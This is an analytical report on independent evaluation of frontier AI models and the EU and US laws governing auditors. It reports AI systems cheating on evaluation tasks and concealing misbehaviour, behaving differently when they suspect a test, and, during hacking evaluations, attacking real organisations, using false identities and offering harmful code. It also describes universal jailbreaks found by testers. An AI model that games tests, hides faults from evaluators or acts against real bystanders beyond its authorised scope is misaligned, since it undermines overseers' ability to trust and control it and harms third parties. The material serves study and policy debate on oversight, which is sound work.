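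The same thing happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. On 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI released it, AISI reported that it and GPT-6 Astra had both broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the safeguards were off, there were no human defenders, and a fault in the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

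AISI showed the prime minister these findings before publishing them. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, had advice ready for British organisations when the findings came out. A private evaluator would find it hard to arrange such a response, so government testing can be useful even when it doesn't affect a model's release.

### What AISI publishes and what it keeps private

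AISI's regular public report, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covers many models at once and makes no policy recommendations. The first edition, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that testers needed several hours to find a general jailbreak in a newer model, up from minutes for the previous generation, but could still get round the safeguards of every system they tested. Such figures show how the industry is changing, but a customer can't use them to judge whether a particular model is safe.

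Developers learn more about AISI's findings than outsiders do. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed before release (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Outsiders can't check how many there were, how serious they were or whether the fixes worked. The case for keeping such details secret is weaker once the developer has fixed the flaw.

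AISI also asks developers not to log its tests and doesn't reveal its full methods to them. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might affect national security.

Even the existence of a test can be confidential. In January 2026 an MP asked which companies had given AISI their latest models, and Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament). But a minister told the Lords in June that AISI had received Mythos and Fable before release, and the Cabinet Office cited the Astra test when reporters asked about Mythos 5.1. The government seems more willing to mention tests that happened than tests that didn't. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, it may have found no problem, still be writing its report, or never have received the model.

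AISI belongs to an international network of public bodies from nine countries and the EU, which Britain is coordinating in 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* gives outside evaluators detailed advice on what to record:

- the purpose of the test and exactly what it measures
- the model version, and whether its safeguards were on or off and why
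- the settings the evaluator tried and rejected
- the uncertainty in the results, and any sign that the model recognised the test

Evaluators should also keep complete logs and use one set of questions to adjust a test and another to calculate the final score. A reader who saw all this could spot many of the small choices that might favour a developer.

The guidance covers only automated tests that evaluators take from others, such as question sets that a computer can mark. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. AISI's supply-chain test of Astra examined how an AI agent tends to behave, so the guidance doesn't fully cover one of the institute's most important recent findings.

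The network's members agree that evaluators should report enough for others to repeat their work. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they have not settled what to withhold when a full account could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The guidance sets no deadline for publication, so an evaluator could follow it fully and still report weeks after the model's release.

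## What can an independent test still get wrong?

An evaluator that takes no money from developers and publishes everything it finds can still reach the wrong conclusion. We can identify which errors come from incentives by imagining a second tester, with no stake in the result, who repeats the test with the same access. If the first tester left out an embarrassing finding, the second would report it. But if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, both testers would probably make the same mistake. In the earlier calculation, better incentives mainly raise *r* and have much less effect on *s*.

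An independent test can still miss problems when the evaluator has too little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the short notice on the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator with more power could insist on more time, but without it, even an evaluator with no stake in the result would miss problems that take more than two weeks to find.

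### Results that don't carry over to real use

A test covers a limited set of tasks, with particular tools and a fixed token budget. When AISI had models attack simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A tester who stopped at 10 million could have reported the result honestly and still understated what a better-funded attacker would achieve.

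Models may also behave differently in groups. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks in its tests. In July, a small share of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on Sol. The targets in OpenAI's tests may have been harder, so the attack doesn't flatly contradict the results. But a test of one agent is a poor guide to what hundreds can do when they share their work. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result.

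### Models that recognise a test

Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it had a reason to. It let the model know that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. It may have answered correctly because it is honest or because it guessed what Apollo was looking for.

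Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model Apollo had previously evaluated, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes good results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it learned that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches clumsy deception would probably catch worse tendencies. But it said it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A well-behaved model and one that hides its faults would both have a clean record, and METR thinks evaluators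 can't tell them apart without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that today's models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. But even without such goals, a model could still behave better in a test than after release.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR mainly measures a model's ability by its time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software, and its score depends heavily on how METR treats those attempts.

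| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

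A tester with no stake in the result could defend any of these choices for some purpose. Counting cheating as failure measures how much of the work the model did properly, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some tasks honestly if there had been no shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives the same credit for finding a hidden answer as for doing the work. That would mislead anyone asking whether Sol can do research, though skill at finding such shortcuts is also worrying.

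METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. A measurement problem that had nothing to do with incentives therefore made METR rely more on the company it was assessing. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, although METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

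The same problem had appeared on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4. METR's first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 hours after people read the transcripts and disqualified successes that came from cheating.

### Systems that change after the test

An independent test can produce a sound result about safeguards that customers never use, as happened with GPT-5.5. AISI's experts tested an earlier version and in six hours found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that worked across many harmful requests. OpenAI then repaired the safeguards, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer reports that OpenAI relied on its own external red-teaming campaigns for that version.

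A model can also change while keeping its name. METR finished evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. On 6 August, OpenAI put an updated version into ChatGPT but kept the July version in its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work service. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two versions by month, but a ChatGPT user who looked up METR's score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could easily apply it to the August version, which METR hadn't tested.

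A test score can also become too low when a developer improves the software around a model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better at long hacking exercises when the software preserved the important parts of the model's earlier work as the session grew. A developer could add this feature after a test without retraining the model.

Testing just before release also misses what a model does during training or internal use. For example, an unreleased prototype was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

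### Hacking tests that reached real organisations

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began the transcript search that uncovered its first three break-ins. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the three models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. In one incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

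These models took real systems for part of a test, which is the opposite of the mistake that usually worries evaluators. Mythos 5 first reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, while an internal research model stopped when it realised the same thing. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases, but they suggest that evaluators correcting for a model's beliefs about testing can't assume these beliefs always make it look safer. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual when its honesty is being tested, but in a hacking exercise the same suspicion may remove its reason to hold back.

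Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Three of the four companies named Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests.

| Company | When the incident became public | Real targets reached | What the company said about the contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations | Named Irregular; blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website | Named Irregular; blamed a misconfigured test environment |
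| Meta | 5 August | One organisation | Named Irregular; blamed its misconfiguration |
| Google | 18 September | Three organisations | Referred to "our training partner" |

The entry for OpenAI comes from a statement by OpenAI (2026), and Meta's from a letter by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Google's link to Irregular rests on a spokesperson for the contractor, quoted in Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), who said the incident involved the same issue that had affected the other developers. Google said its model had stopped in all three cases.

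Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", in which the name of a made-up company matched a real web domain. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also pointed out that outsiders couldn't check anything in Irregular's account, which doesn't give the total number of incidents.

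### Four developers, one contractor

If one contractor runs the tests at four competing developers, the results provide less than four separate pieces of evidence, because one fault can affect every result.

Suppose each contractor's test environment has a 5% chance of having a serious hidden fault. If four developers use four unconnected contractors, the chance that all four results are faulty is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. If they share one environment, the chance is 5%. The average number of faulty results is the same either way, but with separate contractors, one faulty result might stand out against the other three, whereas results that share a fault could match and be mistaken for confirmation.

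Sharing a contractor also makes scores easier to compare, because they come from the same environment, and when one customer finds a fault, the contractor can fix it for all of them. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. But Google's incidents happened in May and Anthropic's earliest in April, so neither the developers nor the contractor caught the problem for about three months. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to finish an evaluation. It also says harmful actions are hard to spot in records of hacking tests, which are full of attacks the model is supposed to make.

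The disclosure afterwards is a better example of biased testing than the fault itself, because nobody gained from leaving the internet connection open. In August, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Later that month it wrote that it had timed its account to follow "public comments from all relevant customers", though Google's incidents were not yet public. A contractor normally owes its clients confidentiality, and Irregular may have had a reason not to count Google. Google felt it didn't need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The public learned of them only when The Wall Street Journal reported them,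 about seven weeks after Irregular told the companies.

Having several customers makes Irregular less dependent on any one of them. But the known customers are all developers, and none of them benefits from publicity about its model breaking into someone else's computers.

### AISI's live-internet runs

AISI has no customers to protect, but in late July 2026 one of its tests put outsiders at risk. It had seven models make 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

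In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation. Scientific American reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents used false identities to approach real software developers and offered harmful code to a real project, whose maintainer rejected it. AISI wrote in its technical paper that the attempts had failed and that it knew of no real-world harm (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Incident Report*). AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers three days into the evaluation and contained the incident within about an hour.

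About 8% of AISI's runs involved unauthorised actions, compared with fewer than 0.01% of Irregular's advanced simulations. AISI's agents had permission to go online and Irregular's didn't, so the higher rate doesn't mean the models AISI tested were more dangerous. AISI had listed the systems that agents could attack but not explained how agents could use the open internet, and it thinks this may have contributed to the incident.

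Clearer limits would probably have helped. When AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, the model went after out-of-scope targets far less often if the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. But an evaluator who adds such a warning learns less about what the model would do for a customer who forgets to give one. Removing internet access altogether protects bystanders but makes the test less like a real attack, and Irregular argues that some evaluations need a controlled connection for this reason. A more realistic test therefore exposes bystanders to a risk they haven't agreed to take.

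AISI's independence didn't prevent the incident, though it may have made the disclosure fuller. Within about a week, AISI published a technical report that listed the models involved, the number of actions they took and the times of detection, and promised an independent review. Anthropic also published its account within a week of finding its three incidents, so a commercial stake doesn't always delay disclosure.

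### OpenAI's advice on valid evaluations

OpenAI published its playbook on 29 May 2026, about two months before these disclosures. It asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing several models or testing safeguards, because each purpose needs a different set-up. It also asks them to report the tools, the budget and the software around the model, which OpenAI calls the harness, and to check for cheating, refusals, memorised answers, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance.

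OpenAI has a stake in how evaluators test its models, and it asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own product. But much of its advice to evaluators would make a model look more dangerous, since OpenAI wants them to get the strongest performance they credibly can from it.

The playbook is most useful for scoring choices. It calls for evaluators to show which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions. METR did much of this a month later by publishing three estimates for Sol and explaining the differences.

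Test results also may not carry over to real use. Evaluators should match a safeguard test to the attacker they have in mind, and they should call a score a lower bound if the model's performance is still improving with a larger budget. These practices make a test's limits clearer, but they can't reveal situations the evaluators failed to imagine, such as hundreds of agents working together.

OpenAI's advice to evaluators only partly covers models that recognise a test. OpenAI tells evaluators to look for deliberate underperformance and gives them reasoning traces where they need them, but a footnote leaves open how to test for misalignment or for a model's tendencies. Recognition probably matters most in those tests, because a model could pass just by behaving well when it detects a test.

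The playbook is least helpful for systems that change after a test. A reader who knows exactly which model, tools and safeguards an evaluator tested can compare them with the released product, but only if the developer discloses what it changed. OpenAI doesn't advise evaluators on when a change should require a new test or how to assess models that a company already uses internally.

It also leaves out the risk a test poses to other people. More tools, larger budgets and weaker safeguards can make a test more informative, but they also make a mistake more dangerous. On 4 August, after the incidents at Irregular and AISI, OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and weaker safeguards for outside tests, and how it sets rules for monitoring and stopping those tests.

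## Which laws require an independent tester, and how do they define one?

None of the main EU and US laws on frontier AI requires a developer to have an outsider test a model before release. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but the auditor will check whether they followed the law and their own procedures. The European Commission can test a model itself, though only in certain circumstances. The other laws mostly require disclosure, or set standards for auditors that developers don't have to hire. Most of them also let the developer choose and pay its examiner.

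### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. A high-risk system is an AI product with a sensitive use, such as ranking job applicants. The high-risk rules apply even if the product runs on a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, usually assesses it alone. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of sensitive use. For seven of them, including employment, education and policing, Article 43 as adopted in 2024 prescribes a procedure called internal control, which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (as reproduced by Springlex, 2024). A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has approved to carry out conformity assessments.

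Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the three steps of internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies. Finally, it checks that it designed and developed the system as the documentation describes. No outsider has to see any of this before the product goes on sale, although regulators can ask for the documentation later.

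The remaining area is biometrics, such as software that identifies people by their faces. A provider can choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied the technical standards the EU recognises. It must use a notified body if it has applied them only in part, or if no such standards or official substitutes exist. AI inside a product covered by its own safety law, such as a medical device, goes through that product's procedure, which may also involve a notified body. A hospital scanner may therefore need an outside assessment, while a hiring tool does not.

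A provider that needs a notified body may choose any of them and normally pays its fees, but a public regulator fills that role for biometric systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and bars them from consulting work that could compromise their judgment. But it keeps the same commercial relationship that the implant maker PIP had with its German inspector. The public can see the provider's declaration of conformity and, for most uses in Annex III, an entry in an EU database, but not the notified body's full report.

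These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 43* notes that the Omnibus also amended the article, so some details of the 2024 procedure may have changed by then.

### General-purpose models in the EU

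The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but lets providers use their own staff. The requirement for outside evaluators comes from the voluntary Code of Practice, which Meta declined to sign.

Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, meaning a danger on the scale of a biological attack or a loss of control over the model. The Code allows two exceptions:

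- The developer can show that, for the risk in question, the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception should rarely cover a new flagship model, because a large gain in ability makes it hard to argue that the model is no more dangerous than its predecessor. The second is easier to misuse, because the few qualified organisations may all be unavailable to a developer that offers a short testing period or unattractive terms. The developer first judges whether either exception applies, but it has to explain its judgment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

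Under the Code, an evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the developer for its finances, operations or management, and if the developer does not control its conclusions. This definition does not clearly stop the developer from paying the evaluator. A consultancy that earns a tiny part of its income from the developer might qualify, while a small firm that relies on the same contract for most of its income might not. The definition also omits dependence on the developer for access to its next model, although METR says such dependence influenced its four-company assessment.

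The developer chooses the evaluator and gives the AI Office any report the evaluator has made available. If the developer uses no evaluator, it gives the AI Office its reasons instead. Evaluators control the publication of their findings, subject to their confidentiality agreements. The public may see only a summary of the developer's own report.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It can do so if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can use its own staff or appoint outside experts, who must be independent of every AI provider.

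For such an evaluation, the Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its draft rules for these evaluations also cover access to a model's weights and to the infrastructure that runs it. That would be more access than most outside evaluators have had to closed models.

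However, the Commission does not have to evaluate every model or do so before release, and the Act does not require it to publish its findings. An examiner the developer did not choose could therefore test its model, but most models may never undergo such a test.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois SB 315 became law in 2026 and was the first US law to make large AI developers hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet these conditions, whichever is later.

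The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. The developer cannot hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party".

The Act's definitions do not cover "financial interest". An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly have one. The audit fee cannot count, because the Act allows it. It is less clear whether an auditor could sell services built on the developer's models, as Accenture does with Claude. On a narrow reading, Accenture has a business relationship with Anthropic but no financial interest in it. A court or the Illinois attorney general might read the phrase more broadly, because Accenture's sales depend partly on Claude's reputation.

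Auditors must also disclose the conflicts of interest of the people who worked on the audit and how they manage those conflicts. This could reveal that an auditor's employee used to work for the developer, but the Act does not treat that as automatically disqualifying. It also does not require developers to change auditors after a number of years. An auditor that hopes to win next year's contract has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had.

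One of the law's strengths is that the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks but could make it harder for the auditor to check its work afterwards.

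Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report. The developer initially decides what to redact, and may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the complete version and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. The state emergency agency and the attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may see no more than the public does.

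Illinois requires an independent auditor, but the auditor does not have to test any models. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that requires it to write, follow and publish a safety framework. The auditor also describes any important deviations and examines the company's internal controls. An annual audit may take place months after a model's release.

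### New rules for auditors in California, and disclosure in New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but neither requires an audit. A developer that used no outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so, which would at least let readers compare it with developers that used them.

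On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two more laws, which regulate auditors instead of requiring developers to use them. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney praised his bill, SB 813, as a framework for assessing AI's safety risks. The law requires a state agency to work out, by 1 January 2028, how auditors can apply for designation as "independent verification organizations". But the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that it does not require anyone to hire such an organisation before releasing a model.

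Under SB 813, a developer that does hire a designated organisation can choose it and pay it "at reasonable market rates", provided the fee does not depend on the result. The agency must consider whether the organisation manages its conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from the developer's control and does not depend on the developer for its operations or management. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, including for conflicts that impair independence. The organisation reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but the bill does not require it to publish its findings about a model.

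The other law, AB 1405, sets more detailed rules. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law without joining a public register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the following rules apply to registered auditors:

- They cannot accept an audit if they have a financial, business, employment or other relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable fee does not count by itself.
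- They cannot audit their own work, such as a control system they designed for the client.
- Nobody on the audit may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in it.
- They cannot assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter under audit.

This definition is wider than Illinois's because it includes the words "business" and "other relationship". An auditor in Accenture's position would have to explain why its other business with the developer did not impair its judgment. The law does less about auditors who go to work for their clients. An earlier version barred them from doing so for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted version lifts the bar as soon as a person's part in the audit ends. An auditor who expected a job offer the week after finishing would still have much the same reason to please the client.

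Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy these independence rules. This avoids duplicate regulation, but it also lets large accounting firms rely on rules written for financial audits.

The auditor delivers its report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it. The report must describe any gaps in the access and evidence the auditor received. This would help outsiders, who have often had to rely on evaluators' voluntary statements to learn of such gaps. The register will show only who the auditors are and which standards they say they apply.

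The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 at a hearing. According to Citizen Portal, it argued that a register of auditors was premature without objective standards for judging them, and would "breed distrust". A supporter replied that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements. The Chamber had a point about standards, and the final law partly reflects it by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised ones only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2029, which allows time to write standards.

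### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

Congress is considering a bill that would go further than any state law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create federal oversight of frontier AI, and its full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation". Members of both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

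The bill would license private organisations to verify whether developers adequately reduce catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this model across the country, describes the intended result as a competitive market. Verifiers could use different methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence for poor work. Developers' duties, which include publishing model cards, would depend on their size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

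Competition between verifiers could produce better methods, but it could also reward the least demanding verifier, because developers choosing a verifier have some reason to prefer an easy pass. The result would depend largely on how closely the government supervised the licences. Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

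A federal law could also affect the state audits. The FRONTIER Act developed from a broader draft that included a three-year restriction on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own if the federal standard is substantially equivalent and requires independent audits.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 does not clearly count as a law requiring an independent tester, because it is voluntary. President Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the document is one page long.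 Under its four commitments, each company is to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the third commitment, under which the outsider is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Like the Illinois audit, this mainly checks the company's procedures. The four commitments do not define independence or specify who pays. The outsider's report goes to the board committee, with no promise to publish it. A company could satisfy the pledge by using either METR or Accenture, although the two have very different ties to developers.

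The Accord also has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, so the companies being audited will help set the standards for their own audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the Accord's loophole "giant" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter accreditation, but her question is fair. The California agency that designates auditors will have procedures for removing them, which the Accord lacks.

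### Legal compliance and safety

Suppose a developer's published framework commits it to giving each new model a 100-question biology test and delaying release if the model scores above 60. A new model scores 45. An auditor confirms that the developer ran the test, recorded the score correctly and followed its release procedure, and so finds that it complied. But the model may have refused half of the questions, and someone with a jailbreak might get it to score 80. The model could therefore be dangerous even though the auditor's finding is correct.

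Conversely, a developer could break the law without putting anyone at risk, for example by releasing a harmless model and publishing the required report a week late.

The Illinois Act requires each developer to describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, but lets the developer choose them. A developer with demanding thresholds could therefore fail an audit that a developer with lax ones would pass. Some companies may commit to less if auditors focus on whether they keep their commitments.

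Compliance audits are still useful. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company skipped a test or switched off a safeguard, as Anthropic did with its bioweapon filters in chats with contractors. A tester with only the finished model would probably miss both. Questions such as whether a test took place are also less open to interpretation than whether a model is safe, so an auditor's unconscious bias should distort the findings less.

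In an earlier version of California's SB 813, analysed by an Assembly committee, a covered audit could either verify compliance with state law or assess a model against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition mentions only the controls needed for compliance with state law. Designated organisations must still show expertise in assessing risks, so a developer could hire one to test a model, but the statute doesn't define what counts as passing.

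The FRONTIER Act's standard, that catastrophic risk is adequately mitigated, is closer to a claim about safety. That makes it more relevant to what the public wants to know, but it is also much harder to verify and gives the tester more room to be lenient towards a client.

### When a certificate reduces liability

A developer has more reason to seek certification if certification offers some protection in court. Under an earlier version of SB 813, private organisations would have certified AI systems, and a legal presumption might have protected developers sued over a certified model, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

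Such protection encourages developers to get certified, but it can also make a lenient certifier more attractive. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. A strict certifier would require $20 million in repairs that reduce the chance to 1%, while a lenient one would approve the model unchanged. A developer that has to pay for all the damage would expect to pay $50 million with the lenient certifier and $30 million with the strict one ($20 million for repairs and $10 million in expected damages).

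The table shows what happens if a certificate removes 80% of the developer's liability. For simplicity it ignores the certifiers' fees.

| Legal effect of the certificate | Developer's expected cost with the lenient certifier | With the strict certifier | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $30 million | Strict |
| Either certificate removes 80% of liability | $10 million | $22 million | Lenient |
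| Only the strict certificate removes 80% | $50 million | $22 million | Strict |

In the second case, the developer saves $12 million by choosing the lenient certifier, while the expected damage to other people is $50 million instead of $10 million. Let *k* be the share of liability that any certificate removes, *q*₀ and *q*₁ the chances of an accident without and with the repairs, *D* the damage and *C* the cost of the repairs. The developer gains from choosing the strict certifier only if:

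*C* < (1 − *k*)(*q*₀ − *q*₁)*D*

With these numbers, the developer switches to the lenient certifier once a certificate removes more than half of its liability.

The third case, in which only strict certificates count, is the best argument for legal protection because it makes careful testing more attractive. The developer saves $28 million by choosing the strict certifier, compared with $20 million when certificates have no legal effect. But someone has to be able to tell the strict certifier from the lenient one before an accident happens. If the risks were independent, a lenient certifier that approved four such models would have an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of seeing no accident, so a regulator that revoked licences only after a failure might let it keep certifying models for a long time.

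SB 813 as enacted gives developers much weaker protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A judge or jury could give the audit some weight, and the injured person could argue that it was superficial. The provision applies to the fact that an audit took place, so a developer might cite even an audit with poor results as evidence that it had been careful. Courts have not yet decided how much that would help.

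New York's RAISE Act expressly bars private lawsuits under its provisions, as Illinois's law does, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Someone harmed by a poorly audited model would therefore have to rely on state officials or find another legal ground for a claim.

### The five answers compared

The table shows the position in December 2026, with the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors and supporters describe it.

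| Instrument and status | Who must undergo it | Who examines | Who chooses and pays | Conflicts of interest | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
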